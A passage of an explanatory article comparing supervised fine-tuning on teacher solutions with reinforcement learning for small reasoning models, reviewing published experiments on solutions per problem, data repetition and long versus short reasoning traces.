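# More Correct Solutions or More Reinforcement Learning: Scaling Results for Small Reasoning Models

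## Two ways to train a small model to reason

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while small models have up to about 8 billion, few enough to run on a single graphics card.

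Small models do badly at competition mathematics without further training, and developers have two main ways to improve them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate correct worked solutions. A stronger model, the teacher, usually writes these solutions, and training a smaller model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the problems itself, and training rewards attempts whose final answer passes a check. Both methods can start from the same base model, which is the model before that training. Both can also be very expensive, and since early 2025 researchers have been trying to find out whether spending on more solutions or on more RL improves the model more.

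### One problem and a teacher's solution

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described its first reasoning model, prints a problem from its training data together with the teacher's solution. Take positive real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17, and let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}.$$

For exactly one positive integer $n$, $S_n$ is an integer too. The task is to find that $n$.

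The teacher's solution first treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, then abandons the geometric approach and finds the minimum by calculus: $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. If this equals an integer $m$, then $(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$. The only usable factorization of 289 is 1 × 289, which gives $n^2=144$ and $n=12$. The solution also rechecks its steps after a result that looks suspiciously simple, and ends by confirming that $12^4+17^2=145^2$. A long reasoning trace is a solution that runs to thousands of tokens and includes such checking, backtracking and reflection. The mathematics solutions in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,100 tokens.

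SFT takes the problem $x$ and the teacher's solution $y^*$, a sequence of $T$ tokens, and looks at the probability that the model gives to each token the teacher wrote. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right),$$

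where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$ and $y^*_{<t}$ is the solution up to that point. Suppose the solution has just begun to list the factors of 289. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

The sum has no term for correctness. A word of hesitation counts as much as the final 12, and a wrong solution would shape the model as strongly as a correct one, so people who build these datasets usually check the teacher's answers first. The model also always continues from the teacher's text during training, but in use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the method's built-in limits.

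The problem has a second solution, which doesn't need calculus. If the triangles are laid end to end, their long sides form a path from the origin to the point $(17, n^2)$. The shortest such path is a straight line, so its length is $\sqrt{17^2+n^4}$. This solution takes a different route, meaning that its sequence of reasoning steps differs, not just its wording. A supervised dataset can contain one solution to each problem or many. A dataset with several correct solutions per problem is called solution-dense, and it often covers fewer problems.

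### The same problem and four attempts

In RL the model receives the problem without a solution. It writes $N$ attempts, or rollouts, and a checker compares each final answer with 12 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm for the next step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The score, called the advantage, is

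$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)},$$

with $r_i$ the reward of rollout $i$ and std the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four rollouts. One gets the correct answer, 12, one makes a mistake adding the odd numbers, one answers 17, and one hits the length limit before giving an answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three. Had two of the four succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. Had all four succeeded, or none, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute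 nothing. GRPO therefore learns only from groups with both successes and failures, and the chance of getting one depends on the model's success rate and on $N$.

The full algorithm limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. DeepSeek also added a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, which many later recipes omit. Leave out these limits and the division by the standard deviation and, as Woodward and colleagues show, the loss is to a first approximation proportional to

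$$-\sum_{i} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

For successful rollouts, the RL loss is the same as the SFT loss, except that the model's own correct attempts replace the teacher's solutions. RL also makes failed attempts less likely. But because RL has no teacher, an update can only make more likely something the model has just written, while a teacher's solution may contain steps that the model would almost never produce.

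The feedback is also coarser because each rollout gets a single reward. Training makes the correct algebra in the attempt with one addition error less likely along with the error itself, and a lucky guess of 12 would have earned the full reward.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers score the resulting models in two ways. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that are correct. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

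Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@4 and in how much GRPO can improve them. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems, while model B always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, A's expected pass@4 is $1-0.5^4$, about 94%, while B's stays at 50%. Most groups of rollouts from A would contain both correct and incorrect answers, but none from B would, so GRPO could keep improving A on these problems but could not improve B.

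Real models show the same gap. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that has 30 problems a year, DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0%. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), RL made an 8-billion-parameter model more reliable on that test, raising its pass@1 from 55.0% to 67.6%, but the model didn't solve more of the problems, and its pass@64 stayed at 90.0%. A form of distillation in which the student writes the solutions and the teacher supplies its own token probabilities raised the same starting model's pass@1 to 74.4% and its pass@64 to 93.3%. Alibaba's team interprets the higher pass@64 as a sign of wider reasoning ability, though the increase is only one problem out of 30.

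*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides broader evidence from a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models. The distilled model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. The paper's interpretation is that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, while RL stays within what the base model could already reach.

### What can grow, and what it costs

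A developer who wants to spend more has six quantities to choose from.

| What grows | Method | Cost of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Both | For SFT, the problem, a teacher's solution and training on it; for RL, a problem with a checkable answer |
| Solutions per problem | SFT | Teacher generation, including the wrong attempts that the filter discards, and training on each solution kept |
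| Passes over the data (epochs) | SFT | Training only |
| Rollouts per problem ($N$) | RL | The model's own generation, checking and training |
| Problems per batch ($B$) | RL | $N$ more rollouts in each update for every problem added |
| Update steps ($M$) | RL | $B \times N$ more rollouts for each step |

For example, in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built seven supervised datasets for a 7-billion-parameter model, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions, by varying the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. Their RL runs then used batches of 128 problems with 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, so each update used 1,024 or 2,048 attempts.

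The compute needed for supervised training grows with the number of tokens processed, which is the number of problems times the solutions per problem, the length of each solution and the number of passes over the data. SFT needs much less compute than RL because, as *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, it processes tokens without the overhead of multiple rollouts. In RL, the model must generate each attempt token by token before it can learn from it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, define the budget of an RL run as the total number of rollouts, $C = B \cdot N \cdot M$. They count rollouts because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate during training. Attempts often get longer as RL proceeds, so two runs with the same $C$ can use quite different amounts of compute, although Cheng and colleagues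 report similar conclusions when they convert their results to tokens.

### The DeepSeek-R1 comparison

In January 2025, the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* compared the two methods on one base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained the other by SFT, without RL, on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning solutions. The distilled copy scored higher on every test. DeepSeek-AI concluded that smaller models trained by RL alone need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

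Five months later, the French company Mistral ran a similar comparison on its own 24-billion-parameter model, with a teacher it had trained purely by RL. *Magistral* (2025) reports a near tie and presents it as contradicting DeepSeek's finding.

| Test (pass@1, %) | DeepSeek, distilled | DeepSeek, RL only | Mistral, distilled | Mistral, RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
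| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 |

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) nevertheless counts Mistral's result in favour of distillation, citing average scores of 60.71 against 58.91. Those averages include two majority-vote scores, which take the most common answer among 64 attempts. On the seven single-attempt scores alone, the averages are 54.2 and 53.8, which reduces the advantage from 1.8 points to 0.4.

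Neither model is small in the sense of 8 billion parameters or fewer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives less evidence about models of that size. The later version of the report describes an RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B that reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It also mentions early RL trials on another 7-billion-parameter model that brought no meaningful gain. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, but it started from a newer base model, so the gap reflects both the base model and the training method. RL can even outperform SFT from a different starting point. Woodward and colleagues trained that distilled model further on synthetic physics problems. On three sets of problems drawn from human-written material, RL added 5.6 to 5.9 points and more SFT added 0.4 to 3.3.

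DeepSeek's comparison did not give the two methods equal amounts of training either, and which method got more depends on the unit. The RL run used 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of more than 5 million attempts. The distilled model went through its 800,000 samples two or three times, so RL trained on two to three times as many texts. But SFT made more updates, roughly 25,000 to 38,000 with 64 samples per batch, against a little over 10,000 for RL. RL probably used more tokens. If its attempts were as long as the average supervised sample, about 5,400 tokens, the model generated and then trained on some 27 billion tokens, while SFT trained on 9 to 13 billion existing tokens.

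Stopping both runs after the same number of updates would therefore have ended the supervised run less than halfway through, and giving both the same compute would have cut the RL run short. When two learning curves cross, the stopping rule determines which method scores higher. For example, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that on a 7-billion-parameter model, RL was ahead at a small compute budget and SFT was ahead at a large one.

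Distillation can also work with few problems. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used only 920 old AIME problems, each with one solution by DeepSeek-R1, to lift Qwen2.5-32B above RL-trained versions of the same base. But R1 has 671 billion parameters and was itself trained with RL. DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU hours for its reasoning training, not counting the pretraining of the underlying model: 101,000 for an RL-only forerunner whose outputs helped to start R1, 41,000 for R1, and 5,000 for creating supervised data. A developer who downloads a finished teacher only needs compute to generate the solutions, while one who has to train the teacher first must count that compute too, though it can be spread over several students, as it was over DeepSeek's six distilled models. DeepSeek's table omits the RL run on the 32-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show which method took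 less compute for a single student. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares 1,800 GPU hours for distillation with 17,920 for RL, but this comparison also leaves out the teacher's training and starts from a model that had already learned from a teacher.

RL also requires computation before the final run. Mistral filtered about 700,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 of suitable difficulty by sampling 16 answers per problem in each of two rounds. The second round used a 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral had trained by RL solely for this grading. The final run's rollout count includes none of these answers.

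## More solutions per problem, more problems, or more passes over the same data

When solutions are equally long, the compute for supervised training depends only on the number of problems times the solutions per problem times the passes over the data. Training on 1,000 problems with one solution each for 32 passes takes as much compute as training on 1,000 problems with 32 solutions each for one pass, but the second requires the teacher to write 32,000 solutions instead of 1,000. Collecting more solutions per problem is therefore worthwhile only if the model learns something from a new solution that it would not learn from another pass over an old one. Most experiments change two of the three numbers at once, so it takes some care to tell which one caused a gain.

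### Seven datasets for one 7-billion-parameter model

In the largest experiment on this question, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on their seven AceReason datasets, which contain math and programming problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The first four datasets have one solution per problem and grow only in the number of problems, starting at 36,000. From the fifth dataset on, the number of solutions per problem also grows, reaching nearly six for each of the 383,000 problems in the last.

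To compare the two kinds of growth, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c,$$

where $x$ is the number of problems, $y$ the number of solutions per problem, and $z$ the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two versions of LiveCodeBench. They found $a = 4.831$ and $b = 2.635$, and the formula accounts for 98.9% of the variation among the seven scores. They conclude that adding problems may help more than adding solutions, and that more solutions are a practical alternative once new problems become hard to find.

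Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same number of points but requires more new solutions than the one before. Between the third and fourth datasets, the number of mathematics samples rose by 16,000, and scores rose by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 on AIME 2025. Near the top of the range, a similar step takes hundreds of thousands of samples.

Liu and colleagues rescaled both logarithms to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before fitting, so each coefficient is the gain in points from one standard deviation of its logarithm, not from one doubling. The gain per doubling is $a/\sigma_x$ for problems and $b/\sigma_y$ for solutions, where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm before rescaling. Across the seven datasets, the number of problems spans about 3.4 doublings and the number of solutions per problem about 2.5. So $\sigma_x$ is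 probably larger than $\sigma_y$, which would make the advantage of problems per doubling smaller than the coefficients of 4.8 and 2.6 suggest.

The fit also uses little data, estimating three numbers from seven points. Each dataset is larger than the last and gives a better model, so almost any formula that rises with dataset size would match. In four of the datasets $y$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only the other three provide information about the effect of more solutions. In some of those three, the number of problems grew too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

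The formula also leaves out the effort of adding data. Researchers have to find new problems, check them for duplicates and compare them with the test questions, but they can skip these steps when they add new solutions to old problems.

The step from the sixth dataset to the seventh gives cleaner evidence than the regression. The set of problems stayed similar while the number of solutions per problem nearly doubled, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. Liu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts per problem, which left a standard deviation of only 0.7 points on AIME 2024, so sampling luck can't explain an 8-point gain. AIME 2025 is one of the four tests in their average, but the result suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can still benefit from more solutions to problems that already have several.

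### The same number of solutions from fewer problems

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on datasets of 31,600 samples each, with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question from DeepSeek-R1. Because the dataset size was fixed, more answers per question meant fewer questions, with only about 2,000 at 16 answers each. The table gives the average score, with the standard error, on tests of the same subject as the training data.

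| Answers per question | Questions (approx.) | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 47.5 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 0.4 |
| 4 | 7,900 | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 49.6 ± 1.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 63.6 ± 1.3 | 49.7 ± 1.2 | 25.9 ± 0.3 |

For mathematics and science, the table shows the runs in which Guha and colleagues first removed exact duplicate questions. The programming runs kept duplicates, so they may have used fewer distinct questions than the table lists.

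In all three subjects, the scores for 1 and 16 answers per question differ by less than two standard errors. Fifteen of every sixteen questions could therefore be replaced with new answers to the remaining ones without a clear loss. Guha and colleagues infer that varied questions may bring limited benefits when the answers become more varied. In mathematics, though, one answer per question scored highest, which agrees with the regression for AceReason. That ranking comes from the full results in the appendix, which describes mathematics as the exception, whereas the paper's main text ranks 4 answers first in mathematics.

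Because the total number of samples was fixed, this experiment shows how well extra solutions can replace problems. It doesn't show how much they add to an existing set of problems, which a developer who has run out of problems needs to know. Guha and colleagues nevertheless chose 16 answers per question for their final dataset because this let them enlarge a source sixteenfold. Of the dataset's 1.2 million samples, 850,000 are in mathematics, or about 53,000 questions at 16 answers each. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset reached 53% on AIME 2025.

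Extra answers per problem may be a poor substitute for more problems until a dataset has some minimum number of problems. *SIEVE* (2026), which trains models to absorb information given in natural language, compares datasets with equal numbers of teacher generations. With about 4,000 generations in total, distinct queries with one answer each did better than 512 queries with 8 answers each. With about 8,000 generations, using 1,024 queries with 8 answers each did slightly better.

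The choice of problems mattered more than the number of answers. When Guha and colleagues took all their mathematics questions from the best single source, the model averaged 60.1 on mathematics tests, compared with 50.3 for a mixture of sixteen sources. Choosing the questions that drew the longest responses from another language model gave 66.0, compared with 56.6 for a random selection. A larger, more varied set of problems can therefore be worse than a smaller one if the added problems are weaker.

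Guha and colleagues also tested whether the answers need to be correct. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and kept 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, training on answers verified by a GPT model gave an average score of 61.4, and training on answers that agreed with the majority gave 62.3. Training on a random half of the answers gave 64.8. Training on all 63,200 gave 65.6, though this run used twice as much data. In science and programming, filtering also did not clearly beat using every answer, and the final dataset contains unfiltered answers. Filtering may do harm by removing hard problems, where teachers make more mistakes, but this experiment didn't isolate that effect.

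### Ninety problems with twenty solutions each

*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from multiple solutions in a side experiment. Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct was trained on combinatorics and probability problems, with solutions of about 10,000 tokens written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B. One series of models trained on 90 problems with up to 20 correct solutions each, and the other on up to 1,800 problems with one solution each. At the largest size, both datasets had 1,800 samples, and both models made 12 passes in batches of 16, or 1,350 updates. The model trained on 90 problems reached a pass@1 of 11.5%, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on 1,800 problems.

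Both percentages are scores on training problems. Chen and colleagues tested the first model on the same 90 problems it had trained on, and the second on 200 drawn at random from its 1,800. The first model had trained on each of its test problems 240 times, with 20 solutions over 12 passes, and the second only 12 times. The comparison therefore shows that a small model learns particular problems better when it trains on them more often and with more solutions, but not that it solves new problems better. Chen and colleagues note that training on more problems generalizes more widely.

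Their measure does fit their purpose, which was to prepare the model for RL on those same problems, because GRPO can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. The evidence that multiple solutions help on new problems is mixed. In the main experiment, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training on the solution-dense dataset gave higher scores before RL on two of four mathematics test sets and lower scores on the other two.

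Chen and colleagues also asked how many solutions a problem needs before the model can solve it. They trained seven 1.5-billion-parameter models on the 90 problems, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 solutions per problem. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The minimum number of solutions had a long-tailed distribution, with a minority of problems needing many more than the rest. They suggest that harder problems contain more complex logic, which a single solution may not convey.

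Two features of the design could produce such a tail even if the variety of solutions had no effect. First, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt gets at least one correct answer in 16 attempts only 56% of the time, so some problems seem to need more solutions because of bad luck. Second, models given more solutions also received more training. Every model made 12 passes over its data, so the one with 10 solutions per problem made about 675 updates, compared with 68 for the one with a single solution.

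The models might also have memorized the solutions. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured how much of each attempt's opening matched a training solution token for token. The average was below 10% for every model, so verbatim copying is not the explanation. But the answer to a counting problem is often a single number, and a model could write an argument that looks new and still end with a memorized number.

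They repeated the comparison of 90 and 1,800 problems with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. The advantage of multiple solutions became significant beyond five solutions per problem and was no smaller for the 7B model. They again scored each model on its own training problems, so the results cover larger models but not new problems.

### What repetition can do without new solutions

A model that trains on twenty solutions to a problem instead of one also sees the problem twenty times as often. If frequent exposure is enough, more passes over fewer solutions would provide it with less effort. Some well-known reasoning recipes already rely on repetition. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) points out that s1 and LIMO make 5 and 15 passes, respectively, over a thousand solutions or fewer.

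Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect directly. They took nested samples of 200 to 51,200 solutions with long reasoning traces, covering mathematics, programming and other tasks. Each update used one solution, so 51,200 updates allowed one pass over the largest set, 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, or 128 passes over 400. Every run started from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 solutions, which should have favoured the single pass.

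The single pass did worst in most of these comparisons. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 51,200 updates. The memorization column gives the share of tokens in the training solutions that matched the Olmo model's top prediction.

| Passes | Solutions | Olmo3-7B | Memorization, Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
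| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

With 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, Olmo3-7B reached 39%, compared with 17% for one pass over 51,200. Its coverage was also higher, at 73.7% compared with 40.1%. The gains level off as the model approaches predicting every token of its training solutions correctly, and Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using this sign of memorization to decide when to stop. At that point the model is overfitting by the usual standard, because its loss on solutions outside the training set is rising. The 4-billion-parameter model did best after 8 passes, when it correctly predicted 96.1% of the tokens in its training solutions, but by 128 passes it had lost more than half of its accuracy.

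Repetition helps partly because it teaches the model to finish its attempts. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts within the 30,000-token limit after one pass over the data, and 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished attempt has no final answer, so it counts as wrong however good its reasoning is.

Detailed results for GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, make it possible to separate how often a model finishes its response from how often it solves the problem. They cover 792 attempts per model, after the same number of training updates.

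| Passes | Attempts finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy tripled, from 13% to 40%, and so did the share of finished attempts, while accuracy among finished attempts hardly changed. Arithmetically, the higher finishing rate accounts for the whole gain on this test, but reasoning may also have improved. The one-pass model probably finished mostly on easier questions, while the 16-pass model was about as accurate on nearly all the questions. Random guessing also scores 25% on questions with four options. Guessing is of little use on AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, but Kopiczko and colleagues don't break down the AIME results this way.

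Training on incorrect solutions provides more evidence that the model learns something other than the facts in each solution. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions by whether the final answer was correct, then trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on 400 correct solutions and another on 400 incorrect ones, each for 16 passes. The model trained on incorrect solutions scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%), but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). The two sets covered different problems, and the teacher probably failed on harder ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that exposure to difficult reasoning may help even when the answer is wrong. A solution with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps. The result fits the failure of answer filtering in *Open Thoughts*, but neither experiment compares correct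 and incorrect solutions to the same problems.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that training of this kind may bring out abilities the base model already has, rather than teach new ones. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows where the gains might stop for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. It divided the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. Training on about 500 to 1,000 long traces, from any branch of mathematics, raised accuracy on medium problems from about 10% to 90%. On hard problems, accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the number of traces and flattened near 65%. A few hundred examples may be enough to make a model reason at length, but it needs far more data to carry out many difficult steps without an error.

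More data can still help when training repeats it. When Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of passes at 16 and raised the number of solutions by Qwen3-8B from 400 to 1,600, average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase barely raised accuracy, from 20.6% to 20.8%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 14-billion-parameter model. At 640 updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, beat both but used eight times the training compute.

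These results differ from findings in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, where repeated data is at best nearly as good as new data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that four passes near the compute-optimal budget add only about 0.01 bits per byte of loss. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each additional pass does more damage than the last. But these studies measure loss on text, and in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, accuracy improved while that kind of loss got worse.

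### A comparison that would separate variety from repetition

Kopiczko and colleagues traded the number of different samples against the number of passes. They didn't vary the number of solutions per problem, so their experiment doesn't show whether a second solution is worth more than a second look at the first. A direct test would keep the problems and the number of exposures to each one fixed, and vary only how many different solutions make up those exposures. With 1,000 problems and 32 exposures, for example, it would need three runs:

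| Solutions per problem | Passes | Exposures per problem | Solutions the teacher writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 32,000 |

With the same average solution length, all three runs would use the same training compute. The models would have to be tested on new problems, with separate results for how often they finish and how often their finished answers are correct. If the three models scored the same, exposure would explain the benefit of solution-dense datasets, and most of the money spent on the teacher would be wasted. If scores rose with the number of solutions, variety would have a benefit beyond exposure. Another set of runs would then be needed to find out whether that benefit comes from different routes or just different wording.

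By this standard, the experiment with 90 problems is missing a comparison run. Chen and colleagues could have trained a model on one solution to each problem for 240 passes, which would match the 240 exposures per problem and 1,350 updates of the model trained on 20 solutions per problem. Its score would show how much of the 11.5% comes from training on the same problems repeatedly.

The AceReason datasets come closer to isolating variety. Liu and colleagues trained on each dataset until accuracy levelled off. With the sixth dataset, accuracy rose over the first five passes and levelled off by the sixth pass, so repeating those solutions further had largely stopped helping. The seventh dataset, with almost twice as many solutions to similar problems, still led to a better model. This favours variety, but not conclusively, because training on the seventh dataset also involved nearly twice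 as many updates in the same number of passes. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of several passes to exposure bias, which suggests that repetition and variety may help in different ways.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* varies only repetition and finds that its effect depends on when the model is tested. Repetition looked harmless at the end of reasoning training. After one more pass of training on everyday instructions, at the original learning rate, the model that had seen its solutions once performed as before, while the model trained on repeats performed worse. Both had learned through an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. The size of these added weights affects how far each later update moves the model. When the adapter was merged into each model and a new one was trained, the new adapter moved both models by similar amounts.

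The same experiments suggest that new solutions might be worth producing when the base model lacks the skill being trained. On a synthetic skill that the base model lacked, repetition mainly reduced how much the model learned. On the ordinary reasoning problems, training changed when the model reasoned but not how well, so new solutions had little to add.

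## When solutions are too long for the model that learns from them

Every solution in CoScale-RL's supervised dataset reached the correct answer. Yet training on about 30,000 of them left a 0.5-billion-parameter model no better than before on three of four mathematics test sets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was probably much longer than the base model could handle, which kept the gains from transferring. Their trained models wrote about 8,000 tokens per attempt. Without this training, the same model, Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct, answers a MATH-500 problem in about 940 tokens, according to Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*

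Chen and colleagues did not test this conjecture. It could be tested by training the same model on shorter solutions to the same problems, and other groups have run experiments of this kind.

### Short and long solutions to the same problems

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned models on problems from the MATH dataset. One copy of each model learned from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each copy made two passes over the roughly 5,400 problems that both teachers solved. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

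| Model | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

All five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored higher after training on short solutions, while all five larger models scored higher after training on long ones. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Some of the differences are tiny. Each model answered each test problem once, so a single AIME problem changes the five-test average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap for Llama-3.2-3B. The consistent pattern across ten models is better evidence than any one model's result.

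Parameter count only roughly predicts which models can use long traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, and base models had larger gaps than instruction-tuned ones. Li and colleagues conjecture that small models lack the necessary mathematical knowledge. A teacher's size can also be an obstacle. In another comparison, using two ordinary instruction-tuned teachers, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 16.9 with the 72-billion-parameter teacher and 20.4 with the 3-billion-parameter one.

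As a remedy, Li and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 after training on this mixture, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long traces alone. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 576 after training on short solutions and 3,385 after training on long traces. Llama-3.2-3B also did best with the mixture, at 35.1.

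These scores don't show whether the training helped. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiments on the Qwen models with Li's data and code, and added each model's score before training. Training had made the student worse in most combinations of student and teacher. Much of the comparison between long and short solutions therefore measures how much each harmed the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that recent instruction-tuned models already reason well, so training on a few thousand more solutions may disrupt that ability more than improve it, though they leave the exact mechanism open.

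Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a flaw in the test of mixed distillation. Li's code used batches ten times larger for mixtures than for single-teacher data, with the same number of passes over the data, so the models trained on mixtures made only a tenth as many updates. Fewer updates alone reduced the damage. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with the large batches for every method, the large teacher's solutions worked as well as a mixture of large-teacher and small-teacher solutions, or better. Nobody has similarly shown that fewer updates explain the benefit of mixing long and short solutions, but the advantage of that mixture for 3-billion-parameter models is now in doubt.

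### From 8,000 to 220,000 long traces

Five thousand traces may be too few. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six datasets of 8,000 to 220,000 long traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, with one correct solution per problem. They scored each model by its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another American school contest) and MATH-500, with several attempts per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

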